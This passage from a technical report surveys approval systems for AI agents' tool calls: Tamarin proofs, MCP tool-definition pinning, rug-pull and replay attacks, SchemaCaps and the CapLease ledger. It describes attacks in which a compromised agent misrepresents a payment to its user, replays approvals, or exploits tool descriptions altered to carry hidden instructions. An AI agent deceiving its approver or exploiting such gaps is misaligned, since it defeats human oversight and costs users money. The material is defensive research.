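Kodathala and colleagues analyzed ASU with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a statement about a protocol or find an attack that disproves it. Its proofs cover any number of sessions. The attacker in the model controls the agent, chooses every call, reads everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message.

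The researchers wrote 53 such statements, called lemmas, about ASU and several weaker designs, and Tamarin's result for each matched what they expected. They expected many of the lemmas to fail, so the 53 results are not 53 guarantees about ASU. The failures help check the model, because a model in which no attack ever succeeded would be suspicious.

The main result is that if a call runs, the user approved that call beforehand. It depends on three stated assumptions:

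- The user decides from the details that the gateway displays, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the phone can register the first signing key for an account.
- The page on the phone displays the same call that it asks the phone to sign.

Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers dropped one of these. Without the first, for example, the agent can request a payment of 500 to an attacker but describe it to the user as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the user approves it. The signature still covers the real payment, so the record is accurate, but the attacker already has the money.

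The single-use lemma, which limits each approval to one execution, does not depend on any of the three assumptions. Even if a user is completely misled, their approval allows only one bad payment rather than 600.

Two of the weaker designs test limits on the number of calls separately from limits on their content. One omitted the step that marks an approval as consumed. Tamarin found a way to execute a call twice in that design, but all the other main properties still held, including the link between the approval and the exact call. The other design marked approvals as consumed but didn't tie them to a call. It passed the single-use lemma and failed both lemmas about the link. A fingerprint and a record of use therefore can't substitute for each other.

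The model leaves out the protocol's nonces and expiry times because each approval already has a fresh identifier that can be used only once. The proof therefore supports the principle of retiring a unique value after use, whether a system calls it a nonce or an identifier, but it doesn't cover how long to keep the records. Every step in a Tamarin model is also indivisible, so the proof doesn't apply to a gateway that checks an approval's status and changes it in separate database operations.

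### Microsoft's action-bound design

The ASU paper acknowledges that its ideas are not new. One of the closest earlier designs is in the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project for applying security rules to agents while they run, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* documents the project's main design choices in numbered records, each giving the context, the decision and its consequences. ADR 0030, which the project accepted in June 2026, covers approvals.

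Kodathala and colleagues report that ADR 0030 computes a fingerprint of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action executes and refuses the action if any check fails. It also doesn't allow a language model's output to replace human approval. When the researchers ran the code, it rejected arguments that had changed after approval and accepted each approval only once. They called it the strongest design they had tested from another group.

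ADR 0030 and ASU both prevent replay. They differ mainly in the evidence they leave for an auditor. In ASU, the user's phone signs the action, so an outside auditor with the user's public key can confirm the approval later. ADR 0030 does not require the approver to sign, so an auditor has to trust the system's own log. It also leaves the display of the request to the application that uses it.

The tests also showed that when the toolkit puts a call into canonical form, it writes decimal numbers as Python does instead of following the standard it otherwise uses. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different fingerprint in a checker written in another programming language. The mismatch would make the checker reject a call that the user had approved, but it wouldn't let an unapproved call through.

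### A registry for the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed for agents that pay when the user isn't present. The user signs a mandate, an authorization with set limits, and the agent presents it later. Lan and colleagues at eBay argue that AP2 specifies signatures and expiry times but does not require the party checking a mandate to refuse one that has already been used. They propose a service between agents and merchants that would check each mandate against a registry of used nonces (single-use numbers). It would also compare a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope with the hash in the mandate.

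The researchers tested four versions of the service in a simulation. With only signature and expiry checks, it stopped none of the attacks. Adding the nonce registry stopped repeated use of a mandate for the same purpose, but not its use for another task or merchant. Adding the hash comparison instead stopped only use for another task or merchant. Only the version with both stopped all the attacks. These results agree with the table above, but they aren't independent evidence because they follow almost directly from the rules the researchers programmed. They also don't show how often real mandates are replayed.

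The simulation probably makes AP2 look weaker than it is. Kodathala and colleagues tested the protocol's reference implementation, the example code published with it, and it rejected all their attempts to redirect a payment or change its amount. The two teams may have worked with different versions, and a specification can leave out checks that its example code performs. The teams' findings are closer on how AP2 counts payments. Kodathala and colleagues found that an AP2 spending limit applies to the total of several payments only if the developer stores the earlier ones. Otherwise, two payments each below the limit both go through, even if their total exceeds it.

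The registry would add little delay and use little memory. Even at 10,000 transactions a second, each check in the simulation took just under 4 milliseconds, including about 1 millisecond for the registry. Lan and colleagues put the registry's peak memory at about 12 megabytes and conclude that memory stops growing as the validity period lengthens. But their test lasted only ten seconds, so the registry never held more than about 100,000 nonces, however long each remained valid. At 120 bytes per nonce, a service running continuously at that rate with a 60-second validity period would need about 72 megabytes, which is six times their figure but still small for a server.

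### The European rule on payment codes

European banks had to solve the same problem for human customers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs the codes that authenticate electronic payments. Article 4 requires the payment provider to accept each code only once. Article 5 ties the code to the amount and the payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. In the Northgate example, these rules would allow one payment of 20 dollars, as would a nonce tied to the exact call.

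The rule fixes only the amount and the payee, so it covers less than a fingerprint of the whole call. That is reasonable for a bank transfer, where those two details determine most of the harm. For a tool that sends email or deletes files, no short list of details determines most of the harm, so a general approval system has to cover every argument.

Even for payments, tying an approval code to two details can be insufficient. Under Article 5, the code for a batch must be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose the firm approves 20 dollars for Northgate and 2,000 dollars for its landlord. Swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so the code could remain valid under the wording of Article 5, but a fingerprint of the full batch would no longer match.

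The EU is revising its payments law, including the rules on strong authentication. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors had approved the package in April. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected that banks would have to comply from the first half of 2028.

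### When a standing permission is the right choice

Many standing permissions are deliberate, and some are harmless. Reading the same file 600 times changes nothing, so requiring a single-use number for each read would only add prompts. Every repeated payment costs money, but a firm may still prefer to approve a series of payments once. If it buys paper from Northgate every week, approving each payment separately means 52 prompts a year, and the approver may soon stop reading them.

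The regulation makes similar allowances. It exempts some low-risk payments from strong authentication, and the European Commission explains why in the preamble. A payer can authenticate once to set up recurring payments to the same payee. Low-value contactless payments can go through without authentication up to a maximum number or total value. If the final amount isn't known in advance, the authentication applies to the maximum the payer has accepted.

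An agent's permission can be limited in the same ways. The firm might let its agent pay only Northgate, up to 25 dollars at a time, with at most 12 payments and 240 dollars in total over the next three months. This replaces 12 prompts with one. If the agent malfunctions on the first day, the firm can lose at most 240 dollars, and the money can go only to a supplier the firm knows and could ask for a refund.

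ASU offers permissions of this type through an "allow similar" option on the approval page. The gateway writes the terms, and the user's signature covers them. An amount can vary up to a limit, and free text can vary up to a set length. All other arguments stay fixed, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. Each permission also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time, and it applies to one tool in one session. The session limit makes ASU's version safer than the three-month example but less useful for a weekly bill.

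ASU adds a limit across all of a user's permissions. By default, the gateway requires a new approval after five actions, not counting those that only read data, or 200 dollars within ten minutes, whatever the user has already allowed. An agent sending 20 dollars every second could make five payments, totaling 100 dollars, before needing a new approval, compared with 600 payments under the ten-minute approval without a nonce. The limit also prevents an agent from avoiding a prompt by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

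Limits on uses and totals require the same record-keeping as a nonce, which is in effect a permission with a maximum of one use. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), a draft internet standard, points out that a permission with no stored state can't account for cumulative budgets or for whether an approval is still open. The system must also update its counter atomically. Otherwise, if one use remains and two requests read the counter at the same time, both will go through.

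A Tamarin proof shows that an ASU permission cannot be used more than its maximum number of times and that the payee and the amount stay within the approved terms. The proof doesn't cover the free text, so an agent with permission to send status emails to one address could still put something harmful in a message. Kodathala and colleagues could not measure how many prompts the option saves, because none of the tasks in their benchmark repeated a similar action.

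## How fingerprints of tool definitions detect change

A single-use number stops an agent from repeating a payment, but it doesn't show whether `send_payment` is still the tool that the firm approved in March. To check that, the host can pin the tool by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition.

Many hosts don't do this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that a server users already trust can often change its capabilities or data access without a new approval.

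### From a definition to a stored fingerprint

For each tool, the host follows these steps:

1. It requests the server's tool list and keeps each definition exactly as it arrived.
2. It puts the definition in canonical form, so that equivalent versions become identical text.
3. It hashes the result.
4. When the user approves the tool, it stores the fingerprint with the approval, the server's identity and the time.
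5. Whenever it refreshes the tool list, and before each call, it computes the fingerprint of the current definition and compares it with the stored one.
6. If they differ, it hides the tool from the model, refuses calls to it and asks for a new approval.

If D is the approved definition and D′ the current one, the approval remains valid only if H(C(D′)) = H(C(D)), where C converts a definition to canonical form and H is the hash function. The host has to compare the two hashes before D′ enters the model's context. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a changed description could influence the agent even if the agent never called the tool, so checking only when the tool is called would be too late.

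MCP servers send definitions in JSON, a text format in which the order of named fields and the spaces between them have no meaning. Two copies of the same definition can therefore differ as text and have different hashes. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, June 2020) sets out rules that remove these differences. Software that follows the rules sorts the named fields at every level, deletes the spaces between elements and writes each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. The rules forbid two fields with the same name in one object, because two programs might each read a different one. RFC 8785 is informational, not a formal internet standard. A host that compares only its own fingerprints can use any consistent rules, but programs that exchange fingerprints need to use the same ones.

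The table applies the procedure to `send_payment`. Its four-character digests are invented. A digest from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

| Version of the definition | Invented digest | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| As approved in March | a41c | Stores the digest |
| Same content, with the description before the name | a41c | Keeps the approval |
| Description gains the sentence "Use US dollars unless the user names another currency." | 7e90 | Suspends the approval |
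| Schema lists the required arguments in a different order | 2bd3 | Suspends the approval |

The new sentence is harmless, but the digest changes just as it would for a malicious one. To show the user which sentence is new, the host also has to keep the approved text, because nobody can recover it from the digest. The last row is a false alarm, because the order of required arguments doesn't affect which calls the tool accepts. RFC 8785 preserves that order because order can matter in a JSON list.

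Canonical form can also hide a real difference. RFC 8785 treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. If a schema gave the only permitted account as the number 9007199254740993, many programs would round it to 9007199254740992, and the tool definition would have the same fingerprint as one that permitted only the second account. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

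### Identifying the server and getting a fresh copy

An approval applies to a tool on a particular server, so the host needs a reliable way to recognize that server. In the personal software project *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 set up a rogue server that reported the same name as an approved one and offered an identical tool definition. When the host looked up approvals by reported name, the rogue server inherited the approval because its name and fingerprint both matched. When the host instead identified servers by the command that starts them, which comes from the host's own configuration, the rogue server had no approval. A host can identify a remote server by its web address. The MCP specification warns clients not to rely on a server's reported name for security.

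Detection also depends on how recently the host fetched the definition. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server can specify how long clients should reuse a tool list, so a malicious server can influence how long a change goes unnoticed. jkelly-dev1 simulated 12 calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed a tool after gaining approval and set a reuse time of five minutes. A host that followed the server's setting made nine calls to the changed tool before detecting the change. A host that reused the list for at most one minute made one. Fetching the list before every call prevented any calls to the changed tool, but it took 12 requests for the list, compared with two under the server's setting.

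During such a delay, the model still reads the approved description, so new instructions can't reach it, but the tool may already behave differently. The MCP software kit used in the project limits reuse of the list to 24 hours, which is far too long for a payment tool. A sensible compromise would be to fetch a fresh list before payments and other consequential calls, and to reuse the list for the rest.

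### Which parts to hash

A fingerprint detects changes only in the parts of a tool definition that it covers. Approval prompts often show the tool's name and description, but the definition also contains an input schema and may contain a display title, annotations such as "read-only", icons and an output schema.

| What the host hashes | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | New instructions in the description | New arguments, changed annotations, new code |
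| Name and input schema | New or altered arguments, including their descriptions | A rewritten tool description, changed annotations, new code |
| Whole definition | Any edit to the text that the server sends about the tool | New code, and edits to outside documents that the definition refers to |
| Server package | New code and bundled files | Definitions that unchanged code switches later, and changes in remote services that the code uses |

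The small open-source library ai-tool-guard uses the schema-only approach. According to its *mcp drift detection* documentation, it hashes the tool's name and its schema with the fields in sorted order. This kind of fingerprint would have missed the new description in the WhatsApp demonstration unless the schema had changed too.

jkelly-dev1 tried several fingerprints on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. With fields sorted before hashing, a fingerprint of the name and description detected two of the harmful changes. Including every field that MCP defines raised the count to six, and hashing the whole definition as it arrived raised it to seven. The seventh change hid text in a field that MCP doesn't define. The project's software kit discards such fields when it reads a definition, so a host that hashes the kit's output would miss the change. The developer chose the test changes,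 so these counts compare the fingerprints with one another and don't estimate how many real attacks each would catch.

The whole-definition fingerprint also raised false alarms for two of the three harmless changes. The developer eliminated one false alarm, with no loss of detection, by expanding references within the schema before hashing. To eliminate the other, the developer had to delete invisible characters and extra spaces, but the fingerprint then missed an attack that used invisible characters to make a description display in a different order from the one the model reads. RFC 8785's canonical form leaves text unchanged, so it preserves the evidence of such an attack.

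Even when a host detects a change and asks for a new approval, hidden characters can make the old and new descriptions look the same on screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes text made of invisible characters that is in the data a client receives but does not appear in the approval view. The host has to make these characters visible so that the user can see what changed.

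Changes outside the description don't necessarily influence the model. jkelly-dev1 tested five such changes in 120 calls, half to Claude Opus 5 and half to GPT-5.6 Terra, and only a wider input schema made a measurable difference. Claude refused the task in all six trials of that change, while GPT made the call in all six and included an argument that wasn't in the approved schema. The test can't establish a general difference between the models, because it used one task and six trials for each condition, but it shows that a host can't rely on the model to refuse.

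These fields can still cause harm through other software, which is a good reason to hash the whole definition. For example, a host may skip its approval prompt for a tool marked read-only. In the July 2026 revision, a schema can also mark an argument for copying into a header of the web request, where machines along the route may read it. If the argument is an access key, the change exposes the key even though the description looks the same.

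### How mcp-scan and mcp-context-protector work now

In April 2025, Invariant Labs released one of the earliest pinning tools, a scanner that hashed tools so that users could see when a description had changed (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). The scanner now belongs to the security company Snyk, which removed pinning in version 0.4.6, according to *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026. Snyk's documentation for the successor, Agent Scan, describes searches for malicious instructions and other threats but no comparison with an approved version. Guides that recommend mcp-scan for detecting rug pulls are therefore out of date.

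Even the versions with pinning checked only part of a tool's definition. Ameur and colleagues ran version 0.4.2 and found that it hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when a tool's schema gained an argument. It also used MD5, a hash function for which attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash. In principle, a publisher could prepare a harmless and a harmful description with matching fingerprints.

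The security company Trail of Bits released mcp-context-protector as a beta in July 2025. Its *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes the tool as a wrapper that sits between the host and the server, so it can check every message before the model reads it. By contrast, a scanner checks only when it runs and can miss a change that arrives with the next update.

The wrapper uses trust on first use, meaning the user decides whether to trust a server when first connecting to it, and the software then watches for changes from that version. At first, the wrapper blocks all the server's tools and withholds their descriptions from the host. The user reviews the tools' descriptions and arguments, along with the server's general instructions, in a separate program. If the user accepts them, the wrapper saves the configuration and allows the tools.

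If a tool is added after approval, or its description or arguments change, the wrapper withholds that tool and leaves the others available. A change to the server's general instructions blocks the whole server. During a review, the wrapper makes hidden terminal control codes visible by printing the letters ESC in place of the invisible character that starts each one. Trail of Bits' product page, *Model Context Protocol*, still lists pinning and manual approval of updates among the wrapper's features.

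Users can add the wrapper without changing the host or the server, but they have to route each server through it. They also have to review every update, and Trail of Bits warns that frequent updates could make them less attentive. For servers that change often, it recommends that an organization's security engineers review updates centrally.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature can identify who changed a tool definition, which a fingerprint on the user's machine can't do. In June 2025, *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler) proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP under which publishers would sign their tool definitions.

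A publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and makes the public one available to clients. It signs a definition that includes the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the public key and then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

- If the version number is higher, the client asks for approval.
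- If the version number is the same but the content has a different hash, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval.
- If the version number is lower, the client follows a policy to allow it, warn the user or block it.

Blocking older versions is the safest policy. Their signatures remain valid, so an attacker could otherwise bring back a definition with a known weakness.

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved this exact text. If the operator of the payment service turns malicious, it can still sign a harmful definition, and so can a thief who steals its key. ETDI therefore protects against a rug pull by asking the user again, which a host can also do with unsigned fingerprints. The signature lets the host reject changes by outsiders without asking the user, but it doesn't identify the server that delivers the definition. In the basic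 design, an impostor could copy a signed definition word for word, so the host still has to check which server it is using.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a tool called Daily Wallpaper. Its provider changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents and uploads financial files, but leaves the version number at 1.0. ETDI's check, as their pseudocode defines it, would not detect this change if the signed definition stayed the same, because the signature, version and content hash would all match.

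They suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the interface to the service behind it. The hash would reveal a change to the interface, but only if the publisher updated it honestly. It would also miss a change in what the code does if the interface stayed the same, as with the wallpaper code.

ETDI is harder to adopt than a wrapper because it needs new infrastructure for managing keys, and both publishers and hosts would have to adopt it. That difficulty may not be permanent. According to Gaire and colleagues, browser-extension stores and package registries also began as open systems, then adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after malicious packages appeared. Signing would not have stopped the email-stealing update to `postmark-mcp`, because the package's own developer released it.

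### When a change should require a new approval

Pinning treats a spelling correction the same way as a new ability to send data elsewhere. Several rules are possible for deciding which changes invalidate an approval.

The strictest rule is to ask the user for approval again after every change, as ETDI does for every new version. A more permissive rule, based on backward compatibility in software development, is to ask only if some old calls would stop working. Under this rule, making the optional invoice number compulsory in the payment example would trigger a prompt, although the agent gains no new power. Adding an optional argument for sending the receipt to any email address would not trigger one, because every old call would still work.

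Ameur and colleagues argue that whether an approval still holds should depend not on backward compatibility but on authority, and that it should lapse when a change gives the tool more. Their main example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument that accepts any text. A shell is the program that interprets a command, and the same text can have different effects in different shells. A user may have allowed certain commands on the assumption that one particular shell would run them. The update is fully backward compatible, but it lets the agent choose a different shell.

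The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let [S] be the set of calls that an input schema S accepts. A change from S to S′ is backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′]

so every old call is still valid. SchemaCaps, the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, checks for inclusion in the opposite direction, and only for arguments that carry authority. If π(S) is the set of combinations of values that those arguments can take, the approval survives only if

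π(S′) ⊆ π(S)

so the agent gains no new combination. An omitted argument counts as a value, written ⊥, which means that the server decides. Under the old schema, `shell` could only be ⊥. Under the new one it can be ⊥ or any text, so the condition fails and the user has to approve the tool again.

An argument carries authority if its value can change the target of an action, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. By default, SchemaCaps assumes every argument carries authority, so a server can't avoid the check by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name. Users can reduce prompts by marking arguments as harmless in their own settings.

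Removing an argument can also add authority. Suppose `send_payment` required a currency and the firm allowed only US dollars. If an update removes the argument, the server decides the currency, and the firm never agreed to that. In a set of 600 artificial schema changes, an earlier version of SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 that added authority, 24 of them because an argument had been removed. The corrected version silently accepted no such changes in that set or in a second one. This favors simple pinning, which can't make this mistake because it doesn't depend on what a change means.

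SchemaCaps also ignores changes to descriptions by design, which is a serious gap. It would have kept the approval in the WhatsApp demonstration if only the description had changed. It requires approval again when a server stops marking a tool as read-only or starts marking it as destructive, but not when a server newly marks a tool as read-only, even though that change could make a host skip its prompts.

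Ameur and colleagues compared the rules in staged attacks. They replaced the model with a script that always obeyed a planted instruction to exploit whatever the update allowed. Four attacks relied on a wider schema, and in one of them the server spread the change over two updates. All four succeeded under the compatibility rule, but pinning and SchemaCaps blocked them. Both also triggered a prompt about a harmless new `priority` argument, though SchemaCaps stopped doing so once the researchers marked the argument as harmless. In another test, the tool's behavior changed while its schema stayed the same, and every rule let the attack through. Because the script always obeyed, these tests show what each rule permits but not how often a real model would carry out the attack.

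### How many prompts each rule requires

Ameur and colleagues then counted how often each rule would have interrupted users of real software. They installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared the tools in successive releases. Of 1,197 changes to input schemas, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened what a call could contain.

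| Rule for asking again | New approvals for existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Only changes that may break old calls | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps required only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but the two rules required approval for very different changes. SchemaCaps required approval for all 412 compatible widenings. It kept the existing approval after 323 changes that broke some old calls but added no authority, whereas the compatibility rule would have prompted the user for each of them.

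Compared with pinning whole definitions, SchemaCaps avoided 1,359 approvals. However, 807 of these, or about 59 percent, were for changes to a description or title alone, which SchemaCaps does not check even though a rug pull is most likely to alter that text. A host that used SchemaCaps for schemas and also asked about every change to a description or title would have needed at least about 1,450 approvals. Pinning the input schema is a fairer comparison because it also ignores tool descriptions. Compared with that method, SchemaCaps reduced approvals from 1,197 to 645, or by 46 percent.

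The count of 412 widenings overstates the danger because it includes changes such as a higher limit on search results. Two researchers labeled arguments by hand, a third settled their disagreements, and the team concluded that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument that carries authority. These changes were concentrated in a few servers. A simpler method based on argument names flagged 84 changes, 62 of them in two packages and none in the official MCP servers. The pilot shows that such changes occur in ordinary software, but its sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for all servers.

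All the rules would also have required approval for 907 tools that were new in a release. Including these, pinning whole definitions would have required 2,911 approvals and SchemaCaps 1,552, a reduction of 47 percent instead of 68. The counts are per tool, so a host could interrupt users less often under any of the rules by showing all the changes in a release together. The researchers did not ask users how many of the prompts they would have found unnecessary.

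For a payment tool, requiring new approval after any change to the definition is probably worth the extra prompts, because one altered sentence could lead the agent to send money to the wrong account. SchemaCaps suits a large server that changes often and comes from a publisher whose descriptions the firm trusts. Few users can choose between the two approaches now, since Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products and found no client or scanner known to require new approval when a tool's schema widened.

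### Changes that leave the definition the same

Trust on first use gives no protection if the approved version was already malicious. If `send_payment` contained a harmful instruction in March, the fingerprint would keep matching until the definition changed. The user or a scanner has to find the instruction during the first review. mcp-context-protector can use a language model to check for harmful instructions at that point, but this check can miss a well-disguised one, whereas comparing fingerprints is exact.

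A definition can also take part of its input schema from a document elsewhere on the web. Anyone who controls that document can change which arguments the tool accepts without altering the definition. None of the 20 fingerprinting methods that jkelly-dev1 tested detected such a change. A host can refuse these definitions, or fetch the document and pin it as well.

The most important gap in these fingerprints is that they don't cover the server's code. Shen and colleagues list several ways to change a server without changing its interface: adding a backdoor, updating a dependency to a malicious version, or redirecting requests to a computer that the attacker controls. The malicious update to `postmark-mcp` was a change of this kind.

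Pinning the server's package partly closes this gap. Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, pins each server in its MCP catalog to the commit that reviewers examined. An automated job looks for newer commits every night and opens a pull request for each update, so reviewers can examine the new code before it enters the catalog. This protects users only if the reviewers notice a malicious change.

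The firm can't use this method if the payment service runs on the provider's computers, because the firm has no copy of the code to hash. It can limit the damage only with controls that the provider doesn't operate, such as a daily payment limit at the firm's bank.

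## Experiments on changed and reused approvals

Since August 2025, several research groups have attacked approval systems and agents in controlled tests. Some changed an action or a tool after approval, and others tried to use one approval for two executions.

### Attacks that begin after the approval

Kodathala and colleagues compared their approval gateway, ASU, with weaker designs by implementing each as a setting of the same program. Each weaker setting left out particular protections, so differences in results could be attributed to the missing protections. A script played a compromised agent and used one attack technique per scenario. An attack counted as successful only if it left a trace in a mock record of payments, emails and file changes. They ran 27,108 trials in total.

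Four of the attacks began after approval. The agent changed the call's arguments, used the approval a second time, applied a standing permission to a new recipient, or swapped a symbolic link so that the approved file path led somewhere else. In one setting, the approval came from a simulated phone with a valid cryptographic signature but named only the agent's run or session, and all four attacks succeeded in every one of 20 trials. None succeeded against ASU, which ties the signature to the exact call and runs only the call it stored. The changed arguments and the swapped link also succeeded every time against one-time codes.

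All the approvers were simulated. The main one looked at the most prominent fields of each prompt and missed differences at rates the researchers had chosen, for example 20 percent for a changed name in an email address. Some designs tied each approval to an exact call but offered no standing permissions, so the attempt to reach a new recipient produced an ordinary prompt. The attack succeeded in 20 percent of those trials, which only reproduces the assumed error rate.

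ASU's perfect score also depends on the approver. Another simulated approver accepted 30 percent of prompts without reading them. ASU offers standing permissions, so a careless "allow similar" also approves later uses. With this approver, the attack on standing permissions succeeded 70 percent of the time under ASU, compared with 30 percent when the system offered no such permissions.

Kodathala and colleagues describe their main result as expected. It follows from the information stored in an approval, so one trial would have shown it as well as 20 did. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns of a related problem in MCP security tests, where the label given to a test condition can partly define the reported outcome.

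The trials are still useful for checking that the program behaves as designed and doesn't stop harmless work. Every design that tied approvals to calls completed all 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

They also separate the effect of the matching rule from that of the phone. A trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature, gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and standing permissions explain the other three. However, the simulated attacker never took over that computer's display, which is when a phone should help.

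### A second token for the same decision

ASU's replay test presented one approval twice. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, studied a repeat that a check for used approvals doesn't catch. Their example is a transfer of 500 dollars:

1. The user confirms the transfer once.
2. The system issues a single-use token, z₁, which stands for the user's permission.
3. The agent presents z₁, and the bank sends the money.
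4. The bank's acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent doesn't know whether the transfer happened.
5. The agent asks for the transfer again. The system sees that z₁ is spent and issues a new token, z₂, from the same confirmation.
6. The bank sends another 500 dollars.

Each token worked once, as intended, but a single user decision cost 1,000 dollars. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. It affects systems that can issue a new token from an earlier confirmation. In ASU, the second request would go back to the user's phone, and the outcome would depend on whether the user remembered the first.

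To see how often agents make such requests, Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes. After each action, the model received one of four uncertain outcomes. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8 percent). The rate was 58 percent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result, and 24 percent after a restart or a handover to another agent. The overall rate varied little between model families, from 36 to 44 percent.

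Every run included an uncertain outcome, which may be rare in normal use, so these figures don't mean that agents repeat 40 percent of their payments. Repeating the call isn't always a mistake either, since the first transfer may have failed after a timeout. The agent often can't tell whether it did, so the system that issues tokens has to make a repeated request safe.

### How a durable ledger prevents the second payment

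Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each decision and treats tokens as mere copies of it. The record is

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ identifies the user, the operation, its arguments and the account or other resource it affects. The second item, e, identifies the user's confirmation, and b is the number of executions the user allowed, here one. The session and the program making the call are not part of σ, so a restarted agent gets no fresh allowance.

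The ledger takes each transfer through three states:

1. **Issued.** The ledger searches for a record with the same σ and e. If it finds one, it returns that record. Otherwise it creates one.
2. **Prepared.** In one indivisible step, the ledger changes the record from issued to prepared and gives the transfer a fixed key, k. The program that made the change sends the transfer to the bank together with k.
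3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt containing k. The ledger checks the key and closes the record.

In the 500-dollar example, the lost acknowledgement leaves the record in the prepared state. When the agent asks again, the ledger finds the existing record, and the system resends the transfer with the same k. If the bank already processed the first request, it recognizes the key, sends no more money and returns the original receipt. If the first request never arrived, the bank makes the transfer. Unlike a gateway that only marks approvals as used, the system can finish an interrupted transfer without asking the user again.

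Everything in that recovery depends on the bank recognizing k. The ledger and the bank keep separate databases and can't update both in one step, so there is always a moment when the money has gone and the ledger doesn't know it. The guarantee therefore has two parts. Let N_issue be the number of executions the ledger makes available for a decision, N_admit the number it allows to start, and N_effect the number of transfers that actually happen. The ledger alone ensures that

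N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

and only a bank that recognizes retries adds N_effect ≤ N_admit. Xu and colleagues tested a receiving service that ignored the key, and it did produce duplicates.

The user can still make a second genuine transfer of 500 dollars to the same account, because a new confirmation has a new e and so creates a new record and key. But if the software gave one confirmation a new e each time the page reloaded, the ledger would count one decision as several.

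### What the ledger tests compared

Xu and colleagues then ran 282 scripted workflows against their own system and several others, including Progent and SUDP. Progent enforces programmable rules about which tools an agent may use. SUDP, which is similar to ASU, issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. The table gives the share of attempts that got through.

| System | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for an old decision | Same token used twice |
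|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease's ledger alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SUDP has the matching rule and single use, but it still fails in the third column because it records use by grant rather than by the decision behind the grant. The ledger alone fails in the first column because it only counts executions, so something else has to decide whether the action should happen.

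Xu and colleagues built a comparison system, Server Ledger, to find out which part of CapLease provides its protection. CapLease sends the program that executes the call a signed document with all the details of the permission. Server Ledger sends only a reference and keeps the details on the server, but it stores the same records and applies the same steps. It matched CapLease in every replay test, including 28,200 races across both designs in which one process tried to revoke a permission while another tried to use it. A firm that already runs one central gateway could therefore get this protection from a well-designed database table, without a new kind of token.

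The researchers also killed and restarted the software 12,000 times, at twelve points in the process. No transfer happened twice when the receiving service recognized retries. The protection adds little delay, since the three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The ledger depends on correctly identifying equivalent calls. An agent might write an account number with spaces in one call and without them in the next. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, general-purpose matching treated 13.9 percent as different, which would let the agent make a second payment. Rules written for each tool cut this to 0.9 percent, or three pairs. In another 324 pairs, where the two calls had different effects, these rules never treated them as the same, so they would not have blocked a legitimate payment there.

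False information about a tool does far more damage, because CapLease relies on whoever describes the tools to do so accurately. When the researchers marked tools that change things as read-only, unsafe calls got through in 9,302 of 9,584 cases.

### When the facts behind an action change

CapLease ensures that an approved transfer happens once, but not that the reason for it still holds, for example that the invoice is still unpaid. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the time-of-check to time-of-use gap in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that in 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read.

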